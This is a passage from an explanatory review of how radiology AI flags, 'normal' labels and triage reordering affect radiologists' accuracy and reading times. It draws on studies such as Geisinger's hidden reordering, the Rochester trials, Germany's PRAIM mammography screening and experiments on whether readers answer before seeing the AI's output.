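That eye-tracking analysis covers only correctly marked nodules. Matsumoto and colleagues also included 24 nodules without a box, and 12 of the X-rays showing these nodules had a box in the wrong place. The table gives the number of nodules each radiologist found without and with the boxes. The last row is calculated from the published totals.

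| Nodules | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 with a correct box | 67 and 80 | 79 and 95 | 61 and 82 |
| 12 on X-rays with no box | 7 and 8 | 8 and 2 | 5 and 7 |
| 12 on X-rays with a box elsewhere | 7 and 9 | 8 and 0 | 6 and 6 |

Radiologist 2 found 16 of the 24 unmarked nodules without the boxes and only 2 with them. The other two radiologists did slightly better with the boxes. Radiologist 2 was the fastest reader in both sessions, so speed alone can't explain the difference. This radiologist may have searched only inside the boxes, or may have largely treated them as the answer. Their overall sensitivity still rose from 79% to 81% because the correct boxes made up for the losses, so a hospital that tracked only overall sensitivity would not have noticed the problem.

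The best evidence that readers discount findings they have noticed comes from reversed decisions. In the Swedish study, the radiologists changed 168 individual readings from positive to negative with AI, including 57 of women with cancer, and only 6 from negative to positive. The radiologists reversed about a quarter of their positive readings when the mammogram had one suspicious sign, but 6% or fewer when it had three or more. This pattern would be expected if the AI's result swayed them on doubtful findings. But the two readings were six weeks apart, so they may have missed some of the findings the second time.

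When readers give an answer immediately before seeing the software's output, there is less doubt about whether the output changed their answer. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* compared readings before and after the output was shown. In one example, a physician correctly reported a cancer, then withdrew the report because the software hadn't marked it. This is a clear case of a reader discounting a finding the software missed, but a single example can't show how common this is.

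Readers fall into all three habits more easily if they believe that the software rarely misses anything. According to Kim and colleagues, many readers in the Munich aneurysm experiment assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the program for high sensitivity, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might miss.

### Silence and the word "normal"

Radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment saw and heard the word "Normal", while readers in Alberdi and colleagues' experiment saw no mark on the cancer. Both groups missed more cancers, but the experiments are too different to show whether the word or the missing mark reassures readers more.

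Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, compared the two directly, using 152 university participants instead of radiologists. Each participant searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer that the researchers had pasted in. One version showed the message "Cancer Present" beside some mammograms and no message beside the rest. A second version also labelled the rest "Cancer Absent". Two more versions used "Cancer Likely", with either no message or "Cancer Not Likely" beside the rest. In every version, the simulated software missed 10 of the 30 cancers.

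Participants missed more cancers when every mammogram carried a message than when only positive messages were shown (P = .007). Their miss rates also differed more between cancers with and without a positive message (P < .001), which means the software's misses had a larger effect on theirs. False alarms were about equally common in both conditions. An explicit negative message therefore seems to reassure people more than no message does.

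Nobody searched without the software, so the experiment can't show whether the lack of a message caused any misses. In the version with "Cancer Likely" or no message, participants missed a larger share of the cancers that had a message than of those that didn't. The researchers can't explain this, and it makes the lack of a message look less harmful in the combined analysis. There doesn't seem to be a comparable experiment from 2025 or 2026 with radiologists.

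Still, there are good reasons to expect a difference in hospitals. A grey "nothing found" indicator is less ambiguous than a missing flag, and it gives the radiologist a result to agree with. A few of the VA radiologists in Del Gaizo's survey said they checked scans less carefully when the software labelled them negative. German breast screening already uses normal labels routinely (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

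Radiologists who are used to the software can also start to read meaning into a lack of marks. R2 ImageChecker put at least one mark on 73% of the healthy mammograms in Alberdi and colleagues' set, so a mammogram with no marks would have stood out. But triage software leaves most scans unflagged, so a radiologist may hardly notice that a flag is missing.

### Why hospitals rarely see these errors

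Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 head CT scans, of which 1,000 show a bleed, and its software has the 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity of the earlier example. The software leaves 8,650 scans unflagged, including 100 with a bleed. If radiologists would miss 12 of those 100 bleeds without the software and false reassurance raises that to 18, misses on these scans rise by 50%, but that is only six more missed bleeds in 10,000 scans. If the hospital re-read 500 randomly chosen unflagged scans, it would expect to find about one missed bleed with or without false reassurance.

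Nothing draws attention to the six scans, either, because the radiologist and the software agree that there is no bleed. A review of disagreements like Northwell's would skip them, and running the same software again wouldn't help, because it has already missed these bleeds. Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging*, describe two studies that ran software after radiologists had finished reading. The software found 4 bleeds that the radiologists had missed in 347 scans in one study and 2 in 5,965 in the other. Those counts leave out any bleeds that the software also missed.

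Other missed findings are not discovered for years. The Swedish researchers needed two years of follow-up to establish which women had cancer. By the time a patient returns with symptoms, it may be hard to find out what the software showed during the original reading, let alone whether it made the radiologist less careful.

Staff remember catching findings that the software missed. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of chest X-ray prioritisation in the British health service, one staff member reported finding several cancers that the AI had not. Such experiences may make people more careful, but staff cannot report the cancers that both they and the software missed.

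Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, call this kind of reassurance "AI Omission Trust" and point out that an incident report would record only the clinician's oversight. They offer no data. They also argue that making clinicians commit to an opinion before seeing the AI's output can't prevent the problem, because without an alert nothing triggers the requirement. That is true only if the requirement applies to flagged scans alone. A hospital could have radiologists record their findings for every scan before any output appears, and the record would then show if a radiologist withdrew a correct finding. But radiologists might still search less carefully the first time if they knew the software would check the scan too.

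## Sorting head CT scans without showing the flag

FDA clears triage software to get urgent scans read sooner. A hospital could therefore let the software reorder the worklist but hide its results from radiologists, so that the flags can't sway their readings. Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, did this in early 2017, before FDA had created the device class. Later that year, an academic practice in Texas began by showing its radiologists the flags without changing the order of the list.

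### Silent upgrades at Geisinger

Doctors at Geisinger order each scan as "stat" (urgent) or "routine", and the worklist puts stat scans at the top. Radiologists usually read those within an hour, while a routine outpatient scan can wait much longer. *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that took seconds to check a routine head CT scan for bleeding. If it found a bleed, it changed the scan's priority to stat. The radiologists saw no mark or message and didn't know that software was moving scans.

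In 11 weeks the program processed 347 routine scans and moved 94 of them, and radiologists reported a bleed on 60 of those. Only five of these bleeds were new ones in outpatients, so most of the others were presumably already known. One of the moved scans was of an 88-year-old woman on a blood thinner. Her doctor had first blamed her confusion on a sedative. A radiologist read the scan within 39 minutes, and the hospital reversed the blood thinner before the bleed could grow.

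The median time to interpretation was 19 minutes for the moved scans and 512 minutes for those that stayed routine. The paper's abstract and the review by Agarwal, Wood and colleagues both describe this as a reduction from 512 to 19 minutes, but the two figures come from different scans in the same weeks. Radiologists might have read some of the moved scans fairly soon anyway, such as those of inpatients with a known bleed. But that is unlikely to explain much of a gap of more than eight hours, because the list treats stat and routine scans so differently.

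### A pop-up, a mark and a new order

The Texas practice, at UT Southwestern Medical Center, introduced a commercial program for detecting haemorrhage in three phases between September 2017 and March 2019. Radiologists first got a pop-up on a side monitor, then a mark beside the scan in the worklist. In the third phase, the practice moved marked scans up the list. O'Neill and colleagues published the results in 2021. The catalogue record for the accompanying commentary, Bhalla and O'Connor's *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* (2021), reproduces their abstract.

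Neither the pop-up nor the mark had any effect on waiting time, adjusted for the length of the queue (P > .99), or on turnaround time (P = .6). With reordering, scans the software classified as positive waited 12.02 minutes and negative ones 15.45 minutes (P < .0001). The 15.45 falls outside its printed confidence interval, 15.07 to 15.38, so at least one of these figures is a misprint, but the gain is a little over three minutes either way. The gain was largest for scans ordered as routine.

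In this practice, the shorter waits for which FDA clears triage software came from reordering the list. For two phases, the radiologists saw flags that could have influenced their diagnoses, but patients waited just as long as before. The flags stayed visible when the list was reordered in the third phase, so the Texas results alone don't show that reordering works without them, but the Geisinger results do. The Texas centre later reordered its scans for pulmonary embolism too, and waits for scans with a clot fell by about 12 minutes, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-assisted tool cuts CTPA report turnaround, exam wait times* (2023).

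Reordering saves more time when the radiologist is busier. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) models radiologists as servers and scans as customers in a queue, with flagged scans going first. Suppose one radiologist takes ten minutes per scan on average and is busy 80% of the time. Under standard textbook assumptions about random arrivals and reading times, scans wait an average of 40 minutes if the radiologist reads them in order of arrival. If the software flags 13.5% of scans, as in the earlier example of 1,000 head scans, and those go first, the flagged scans wait 9 minutes and the rest wait 45. If the radiologist is busy only 30% of the time, flagged scans wait 3 minutes, compared with 4 in order of arrival. The calculation doesn't depend on the radiologist knowing which scans are flagged.

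Scans with bleeds that the software missed also wait the extra five minutes. Agarwal, Wood and colleagues found two studies of triage before reading and point out that neither examined harm from delaying unflagged scans.

### When a visible flag changes the order

A mark in the worklist can save time if radiologists use it to choose their next scan. Wismüller and Stockmaster tested this at the University of Rochester in *A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time* (2020). Aidoc's software classified 122 of 620 head scans as positive. The system marked 66 of these in the worklist, chosen at random, and left the other 56 unmarked. The average time from scan completion to first report was 73 minutes for marked scans and 132 minutes for unmarked ones.

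The researchers called this significant (P < .05), but they used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The published averages and standard deviations give a two-sided P value of about .06. The times also varied so much that a few very slow reports could account for much of the gap. Still, the trial is a reason not to generalise from the Texas results that marks never save time. It also randomised the marks, which avoids most of the problems of comparing one period with another.

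*Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists' workflow* (2025) gives stronger evidence that radiologists will reorder their own work. It followed two general radiologists at a Seoul hospital for 35 days before and 35 days after the hospital installed a program that detects haemorrhages. These radiologists did see the results. The worklist showed a score from 0 to 100 for each scan's probability of a bleed, and the image viewer showed where the suspected bleed was. The radiologists decided for themselves what to read first.

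Before installation, the radiologists' reading order followed the order of the scans fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 means identical orders. Afterwards the correlation was 0.01. On a typical day with about 12 scans, those with a bleed moved from around seventh place to first or second. Reports also came much sooner for scans without a bleed, which reordering can't explain, so the study's data on reading order are more informative than its turnaround times.

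Accuracy was 99% in both periods, measured against two neuroradiologists who re-read every scan without seeing the earlier reports, a much better reference standard than most hospital studies have. But the program made only six errors in the second period, missing two bleeds and raising four false alarms. The radiologists were right on all six scans, which is encouraging, but radiologists who followed the software's errors a third of the time would still get all six right in about one such study out of eleven. The researchers also excluded follow-up scans and scans with major metal artefacts, which are a known source of false flags. So the study shows that visible scores can change the reading order, but it provides very little evidence on whether they bias the reading.

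### What hiding the flag gives up

If the software detects a bleed that the radiologist overlooks, a hidden flag can't prompt a second look. Geisinger had a neuroradiologist, who didn't know the purpose of the study, re-read the 34 moved scans on which the original radiologist had reported no bleed. The neuroradiologist judged that four probably showed a bleed. Arbabshirani and colleagues suggest that showing the results to radiologists might therefore have an additional benefit. The loss from hiding flags could be larger for findings that nobody is looking for, such as the incidental clots that Alabama radiologists found more often when the flags were visible.

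The Rochester team tested more directly whether hiding the flag leads radiologists to miss more bleeds. In *Re-defining Radiology Quality Assurance (QA)* (Wismüller, Stockmaster and Vosoughi, 2022), the software called 381 of 1,936 head scans positive. The worklist showed the flag for 190 of these and hid it for the other 191, chosen at random. A neuroradiologist then reviewed the scans for which a program found no mention of a bleed in the report. Radiologists had missed five bleeds with the flag hidden and one with it shown. If the flag made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time, the same as the chance of getting at least five heads or at least five tails in six coin tosses. The result fits what one would expect if a visible flag helps radiologists catch some bleeds, but it is far from proof.

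The trial doesn't show how many false alarms came with those possible rescues. As at Northwell, the review skipped positive scans on which the radiologist agreed with the software, so it couldn't count accepted false flags. Because the trial was randomised, falsely flagged scans should have been about equally common in the two groups. If radiologists copied the flags, they would have read fewer of these scans as negative when the flag was visible. They read 17 as negative in all, but the paper doesn't break that number down by group.

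Hiding flags at random also changes what a missing flag means. In the first Rochester trial, about 1% of the scans that the software classified as negative had a bleed. Among all the scans without a visible flag, including the positives whose flags were hidden, about 10% did. A radiologist who knew about the trial therefore had much less reason to feel reassured by a missing flag. Radiologists missed five bleeds on scans with hidden flags, and they might have missed more if they had expected the software to flag every bleed it found.

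A radiologist who never sees the flags also can't notice that the software has stopped working. Wismüller and Stockmaster list possible causes, such as a scanner that isn't connected to the software, a scan that never gets sent, or a result that comes too late. Somebody may eventually notice that no visible flags have appeared all morning, but when flags are hidden, the only change is that the list goes back to its old order. Poor performance is also harder to spot. Two Yale radiologists quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiologists debate the merits of AI for work list triage* said that their colleagues can use the software's heat map to decide whether a positive result is legitimate, which they can't do if the heat map is hidden.

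Someone other than the radiologist can do this monitoring, though, and hiding the flags makes part of it easier. Geisinger's radiologists hadn't seen the program's results, so their reports were an independent check on its accuracy. A hospital that hides the flags would still need an alarm for missing results, but the alarm would rely on software logs.

The last objection is that hiding the flag makes interruptions harder to handle. A flag helps a radiologist who is called away to a consultation decide whether the open scan and the next few on the list can wait. Geisinger's method preserved some of this information, because "stat" marks a scan as urgent without naming a suspected disease. But it doesn't distinguish a suspected bleed from other stat scans, which include every scan from the emergency department. Flags don't rank urgency very well either. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist quoted by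 HealthExec, notes that a widespread bleed into the brain's fluid spaces has a dismal outlook and may be less time-sensitive than a faint early stroke that prompt treatment can reverse.

### What a scan's position reveals

A radiologist who knows that the software reorders the list can often work out which scans it flagged, for example when a routine outpatient scan for a chronic headache appears ahead of scans from the emergency department. At Geisinger, the radiologists didn't know about the software, and it moved only about one scan a day across 13 facilities, so they probably didn't guess. A hospital that used such software permanently could hardly keep it secret from its radiologists.

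The scans that benefit most from reordering are also the ones whose move up the list is hardest to hide. In Texas, reordering saved the most time on routine scans, which started with the lowest priority. A scan from the emergency department would be less conspicuous near the top, but it would have got there soon without reordering.

It isn't clear how strongly a scan's position in the worklist alone affects the reading. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists looked for signs of cancer on the same 47 chest X-rays, with clinical histories that made disease seem more or less likely. Higher expectations led them to report disease that wasn't there. A scan's position could have a similar effect, since it also suggests that disease is likely. But it doesn't name the disease or point to a place in the image, so its effect should be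 weaker than a heat map's.

A hospital could also move up some unflagged scans at random, so that a scan's place in the list would reveal less about whether it was flagged. In the example of 1,000 head scans, 67% of the 135 flagged scans have a bleed. If the hospital moved up another 135 as decoys, only 34% of the scans at the top would have one. For the busy radiologist in the queueing example, the flagged scans would wait about 10 minutes instead of 9. That seems a small delay, although none of these studies tried using decoys.

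### The scans left behind

Moving the flagged scans to the top leaves a batch with very little disease. In the same example, 10% of all the scans have a bleed, but only 1.2% of the unflagged ones do. People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. This low-prevalence effect could occur even if the flags are hidden from the radiologist.

In the best-known test with radiologists, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a Boston hospital's routine breast screening over nine months. With these added, about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

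False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, which could be chance. If the radiologists had only lowered their threshold, the bell-curve model used earlier for the Oxford head scans would predict about 42%. They may therefore have discriminated better in the laboratory, perhaps because they weren't interrupted or because they knew they were being tested. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. They argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real, but that doesn't rule out distraction or time pressure.

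Other experiments with radiologists found little or no effect. Reed, Ryan and colleagues, in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, had 22 experienced radiologists look for lung nodules on 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, and changed only how many abnormal images the radiologists expected. They found no evidence that this affected the radiologists' interpretative skills, according to Health Imaging's *Radiology: Radiologists accuracy unaffected by expected findings*. Evans and colleagues also describe laboratory work by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence didn't change the area under the curve. But that measure doesn't detect a change in threshold, and when Gur's team re-analysed the data, they found a shift in the readers' confidence consistent with such a change.

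These results conflict less than they seem to, because Reed and colleagues told radiologists to expect more or less disease, which is different from spending months reading images that almost never show any. The effect may also depend on training. In *Hip fracture or not?*, specialists became more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were rare, as expected, but doctors from other fields became more willing to. Rarity probably makes specialists more cautious about calling a scan positive, but it is less certain that it makes them worse at telling disease from normal anatomy.

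For triage, the harm is probably small. Even if sorting raised the miss rate on the unflagged scans by 18 percentage points, the whole gap in the Boston study, radiologists would miss about two more bleeds per 1,000 scans, because only 10 of the 100 bleeds are among the unflagged scans. The other 90 are at the top of the list, where disease is common and radiologists may be more alert. Lowering the miss rate there by two percentage points would offset the extra misses, though probably with more false alarms on the 45 falsely flagged scans.

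Radiologists also don't necessarily read the unflagged scans as a separate batch. If they read each flagged scan as it arrives, bleeds remain spread across the day and the overall prevalence stays the same. The effect should be strongest where a backlog builds up overnight and someone reads the flagged scans first, then a long run of scans that the software has already classified as negative. At Geisinger, the program's sensitivity of 70% implies that about 26 of the 253 scans left in the slow queue, or one in ten, still had a bleed.

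## Breast screening in Germany, with normal labels before reading and alerts after it

At 12 German breast screening sites, radiologists could see whether the AI had labeled a mammogram normal before they opened it, but could see the AI's alerts only after they had judged the mammogram themselves. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at these sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

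In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, scores each examination before anyone reads it. It tags roughly the 60% that look least suspicious as "normal" in the worklist. For the 1.5% that look most suspicious, it shows nothing at first. If the radiologist judges one of these unsuspicious, an alert appears with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist has to accept or reject it. The researchers call this the safety net. The remaining examinations get neither a tag nor an alert.

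The tag and the alert carry opposite risks. A radiologist who sees "normal" first might overlook a cancer. The alert appears only after a negative reading, so it can't talk anyone out of a correct finding, but it can cause a false alarm. (Even the reading before the alert isn't completely unaided, because a missing tag is also a clue. Radiologists in the study found cancer in about one in 70 untagged examinations and one in 5,800 tagged ones.)

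### What the alerts changed

For the 260,739 women in the study's AI group, at least one of the two radiologists used Vara's image viewer. The table shows what happened to the examinations that the software classified as highly suspicious.

| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Software found the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Alert appeared after a negative reading | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
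| Conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts, and 9% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. In 873 cases, a radiologist accepted an alert and doctors found no cancer. The conference decided against recall in 536 of these cases, and the other 337 women had further tests that found no cancer. That is fewer than two such recalls per cancer, compared with about six in the AI group as a whole.

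Some of the 204 cancers would probably have been found without the alerts, although the PRAIM researchers say they would all have been missed. In 59% of the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer, and the other could have sent the woman to the conference without seeing an alert. Counting only the cancers that neither radiologist had marked before the alert would give a better estimate.

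Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. The researchers planned to use two to three years of follow-up to find out, since a cancer that a radiologist wrongly dismissed may show up between screening rounds or at the next one.

### Did the normal tag reassure too much?

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds on safety net examinations. The mean was 39 seconds with a tag and 67 seconds without. The study measured these times only in Vara's viewer, so they don't show how fast radiologists would have read the same mammograms without the tag. Mammograms that are clearly normal take less time to read anyway.

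The viewer also has a tab that lists only the tagged examinations, so that radiologists can read them in quick succession. These long runs contain almost no cancer, so one would expect the low-prevalence effect to be strongest there.

The PRAIM researchers argue that showing the alert only after the reading limits automation bias. They suggest that the normal tag may put automation bias to good use by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. They add that radiologists still found 20 cancers among the examinations tagged normal in the AI group.

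Those 20 cancers show that some radiologists kept looking, but not how many cancers they overlooked. The control group allows a rough comparison because the software also classified its mammograms, though both radiologists submitted their reports from a viewer without AI. The rates below come from the published counts.

| Examinations the software classified as normal | AI group | Control group |
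|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Went to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsies per 100,000 | 53 | 80 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

The share of examinations that reached the conference was almost the same in both groups, though it should have been lower in the AI group if the tag had made radiologists clear examinations too readily. These unadjusted figures also show no sign that the tag reduced recalls. In the AI group, the conference recalled 1,905 women with tagged examinations to find 20 cancers, or 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about six per cancer among untagged examinations. By that measure, radiologists gave the tag too little weight.

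The last row is more worrying. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in tagged examinations, but would have found 36 at the control group's rate. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 15. Even if false reassurance caused the whole gap, the 16 missed cancers would be far fewer than the 204 found after an alert. But the gap may have a different cause, because radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI.

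### Radiologists who chose when to use the AI

Radiologists could see the tag in the worklist before they picked a viewer for each examination. Some read all the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then the rest in their usual software. The usual software could enlarge all four images at once, which Vara's viewer couldn't do until an update during the study. Suspicious cases were also easier to discuss at the conference if every reader had marked them in the same program.

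This put more of the easy examinations in the AI group, where the software had classified 59.4% as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group. If a radiologist opened an examination tagged normal, saw something odd and switched viewers for a closer look, that could also have moved a cancer into the control group and made the tag look more harmful than it was.

The researchers had to change their analysis plan. They adjusted for the software's classification and for the radiologists who read the mammograms, and gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group.

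| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, radiologists detected 17.6% more cancers in the AI group (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The group's recall rate was 2.5% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than half of the gain in cancer detection therefore comes from the adjustment, as does the whole improvement in recalls. The mix of tagged and untagged examinations can't explain the change in recalls, because the AI group had more recalls in both categories before adjustment. Presumably, the radiologists who recall many women used the AI more often.

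This result deserves some suspicion because it depends so much on adjustment, especially as Vara employs some of the researchers, but two checks support it. When the researchers ran the same analysis on a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect, they found a difference of only 0.8%. The 204 cancers found after an alert amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the safety net could account for most of the extra 1.0 per 1,000.

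It's less clear how much the women benefited. Of the extra 1.0 cancers detected per 1,000 women, 0.6 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these cases would never have become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

### The case for answering first

*The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* calls this order of work the second-reader approach, in which the radiologist reads the images without the AI's results and then reviews them again with those results. The main argument for this approach is that the AI's output can't anchor an opinion the radiologist has already formed. A matching AI result is also better evidence for that opinion, because the radiologist formed it independently.

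Because radiologists gave a first answer before seeing any alert, PRAIM could also record how often they changed a negative reading to a positive one after an alert. Northwell's review of disagreements after the report couldn't show such changes. PRAIM's record covers only changes in that direction, because the software issued alerts only after negative readings.

Radiologists may still search less carefully the first time with this approach, and PRAIM doesn't rule this out. The researchers could compare how often radiologists in each group initially judged highly suspicious examinations to be clear, but they report this only for the AI group. The idea is spreading anyway, and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, introduces a French study of AI as a safety net for mammograms that the screening programme had classified as normal or benign.

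### Readers who keep their first answer

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues directly tested the effect of when radiologists see the AI's results in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight gave provisional answers first, then saw the results and could revise their answers. The AI gave each finding a confidence score, and a red triangle marked scores of 60% or more.

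The triangle makes the study useful for judging triage flags because the AI's confidence was barely higher just above the 60% threshold than just below it. The first two rows of the table show how often radiologists reported findings on either side of that threshold. The accuracy figures cover findings on which radiologists rarely disagree.

| | Results shown at once | Results shown after an answer |
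|---|---|---|
| Reported the finding, AI score 55–59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| Reported the finding, AI score 60–65%, triangle | 48% | 40% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

Reporting rose by 28 percentage points at the threshold for showing a triangle when radiologists could see the triangle from the start, and by 15 points when it appeared only after they had answered. Radiologists who answered first rarely revised their answers, so the 15-point increase mostly reflects differences between the findings themselves. The remaining 13 points are a reasonable estimate of the effect of showing the triangle early. Part of that effect came from radiologists reporting fewer of the findings without a triangle, which is consistent with false reassurance.

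The early flag had little influence on findings that needed immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of the flagged critical findings when they saw the AI's results at once and 65% when they answered before seeing them. For other flagged findings, the shares were 76% and 65%. This would be reassuring for triage software, which looks for urgent conditions, but Fogliato and colleagues decided on the comparison only after seeing their main results.

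Answering before seeing the AI's result protected radiologists from some of its errors but also reduced how much it helped them. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who answered first and 91% for the others, while the AI alone reached 94%. The AI had little effect on the radiologists who answered first. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the answers that had differed from the AI's.

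Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's results were also less willing to consult a colleague. When they reported a critical finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a second opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% for those who saw the results at once. Committing to an answer may make people more confident in it, or make changing their mind feel like admitting a mistake.

The extra step didn't measurably slow the work. The two groups' average times per image differed by two seconds and their medians by 13, but times varied so much between radiologists that the study could have missed a real delay. The radiologists who answered first gave the AI a lower rating for making them faster, 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2 in the other group.

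German radiologists accepted 48% of their alerts, so people don't always stick to a first answer. They saw alerts on fewer than one examination in 100, and each alert concerned a possible cancer and required a response. The veterinary radiologists were shown 33 results per image, many about minor findings, and could ignore them all. Accepting an alert in Germany was also a minor step, since it only sent the case to a conference.

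Evidence from outside radiology is also mixed. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial in which clinicians worked through diagnostic cases with a language model. Those who consulted the model first scored 85% on average and those who worked alone first scored 82%, but the difference was not significant. Clinicians with only conventional resources scored 75%. After consulting the model, those who had worked alone first improved their answers about the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases.

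### Second readers who doubt the AI

In double reading, one radiologist may see another's findings before forming their own opinion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used this arrangement to test whether radiologists treat an AI program's findings differently from a colleague's. Four radiologists in Strasbourg read mammograms from 220 women, with boxes around the areas that a first reader had marked as suspicious. The first reader was sometimes the AI program and sometimes one of five other radiologists, chosen at random. The four radiologists knew which it was in half of the cases.

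Second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion if it came from AI rather than a human, mostly because they removed the AI's false marks. They also missed 32 of the 52 cancers that first readers had missed, but that count combines human and AI first readers and includes cancers the second readers might have missed anyway.

The doubled odds may exaggerate how sceptical the radiologists were of AI. In half the cases they didn't know who had made the marks, so they couldn't have doubted a mark because it came from an AI. The AI's errors may have been easier to recognise. Second readers removed 63% of its false marks on large calcifications, which are usually harmless, but only 21% of those on benign masses.

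Second readers seemed to become more critical when told who had read first, and the correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1% (P = .03). The study must define this rate in an unusual way, since its table implies that second readers corrected 213 of 446 first-reader errors, or 48%.

Their scepticism also led second readers to dismiss a cancer that the AI had correctly marked in 13 readings. They never dismissed a cancer that a human colleague had correctly marked. Final accuracy was lower after an AI first reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), because the AI had raised more false alarms than the second readers removed. A hospital therefore can't count on radiologists' scepticism to make up for a program that raises too many false alarms.

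### Showing how sure the software is

Another idea is to tell radiologists when to doubt the output. Vara's software does a version of this by not classifying examinations when its confidence is low. At the Radiological Society of North America's meeting, which ended on 3 December 2026, a team including the Harvard breast radiologist Manisha Bahl presented a display that puts each mammogram in one of three zones: reliable positive, reliable negative, or uncertain, in which case radiologists should rely on their own judgement.

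Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*, reports a mean sensitivity of 95% with this display, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. The share of negative readings that were correct was 94.6%, 71.1% and 66.4% respectively. The last two values are low enough to imply that roughly half of the mammograms showed cancer, so these figures are of little use for judging ordinary screening.

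Specificity and the area under the curve did not differ significantly. If the increase of 33 percentage points in sensitivity came from better discrimination, the area under the curve should have risen too. The readers may have partly lowered their threshold instead, or the study may have been too small to detect the other changes. Hall doesn't give the number of readers.

None of these figures measures automation bias. To measure it, the team would have to report how often readers followed each display when the AI was wrong. The most important cases would be cancers in the reliable negative zone, because a radiologist may search less carefully when told a negative result is reliable than when shown an ordinary negative result. Bahl said that larger reader studies are needed.

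Other work tests only whether the software's confidence predicts its accuracy. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch strategy that uses the AI's confidence. Applied retrospectively to more than 40,000 examinations, it cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or cancer detection. This suggests the confidence estimates were useful for sorting examinations, but a retrospective calculation can't show how radiologists would react to seeing them.

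### When minutes matter and nobody reads second

An alert that appears only after the radiologist has read the scan can't get an emergency scan read sooner. A hospital could combine it with the sorting that Geisinger used. The software would move a suspicious head scan up the list without marking it, then show an alert only if the radiologist found no bleed. None of these studies tried that combination.

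The extra work would probably be modest. In the earlier example of 1,000 head scans, the software flags 135. A typical general radiologist would see no bleed on about 55 of those, and so would get about 55 alerts instead of 135. Eleven of them, or one in five, would be correct. At a minute each, about the time a false flag seemed to add at the VA, checking them would take just under an hour per 1,000 scans.

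The alert would be harder to time in emergencies than in screening. A radiologist may tell the stroke team by phone that there is no bleed before finishing the report. If the alert appears only when the report is complete, the patient may already have received a clot-dissolving drug. To prevent this, the radiologist would have to record a verdict before calling, which is difficult to enforce in an emergency. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* recommends showing AI results during the reading in emergencies because it is faster.

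Time pressure may also make visible AI output more harmful. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts under time pressure were no more likely than usual to abandon a correct answer after wrong AI advice. But they gave the AI's estimates more weight, and relying on the AI was associated with larger drops in performance.

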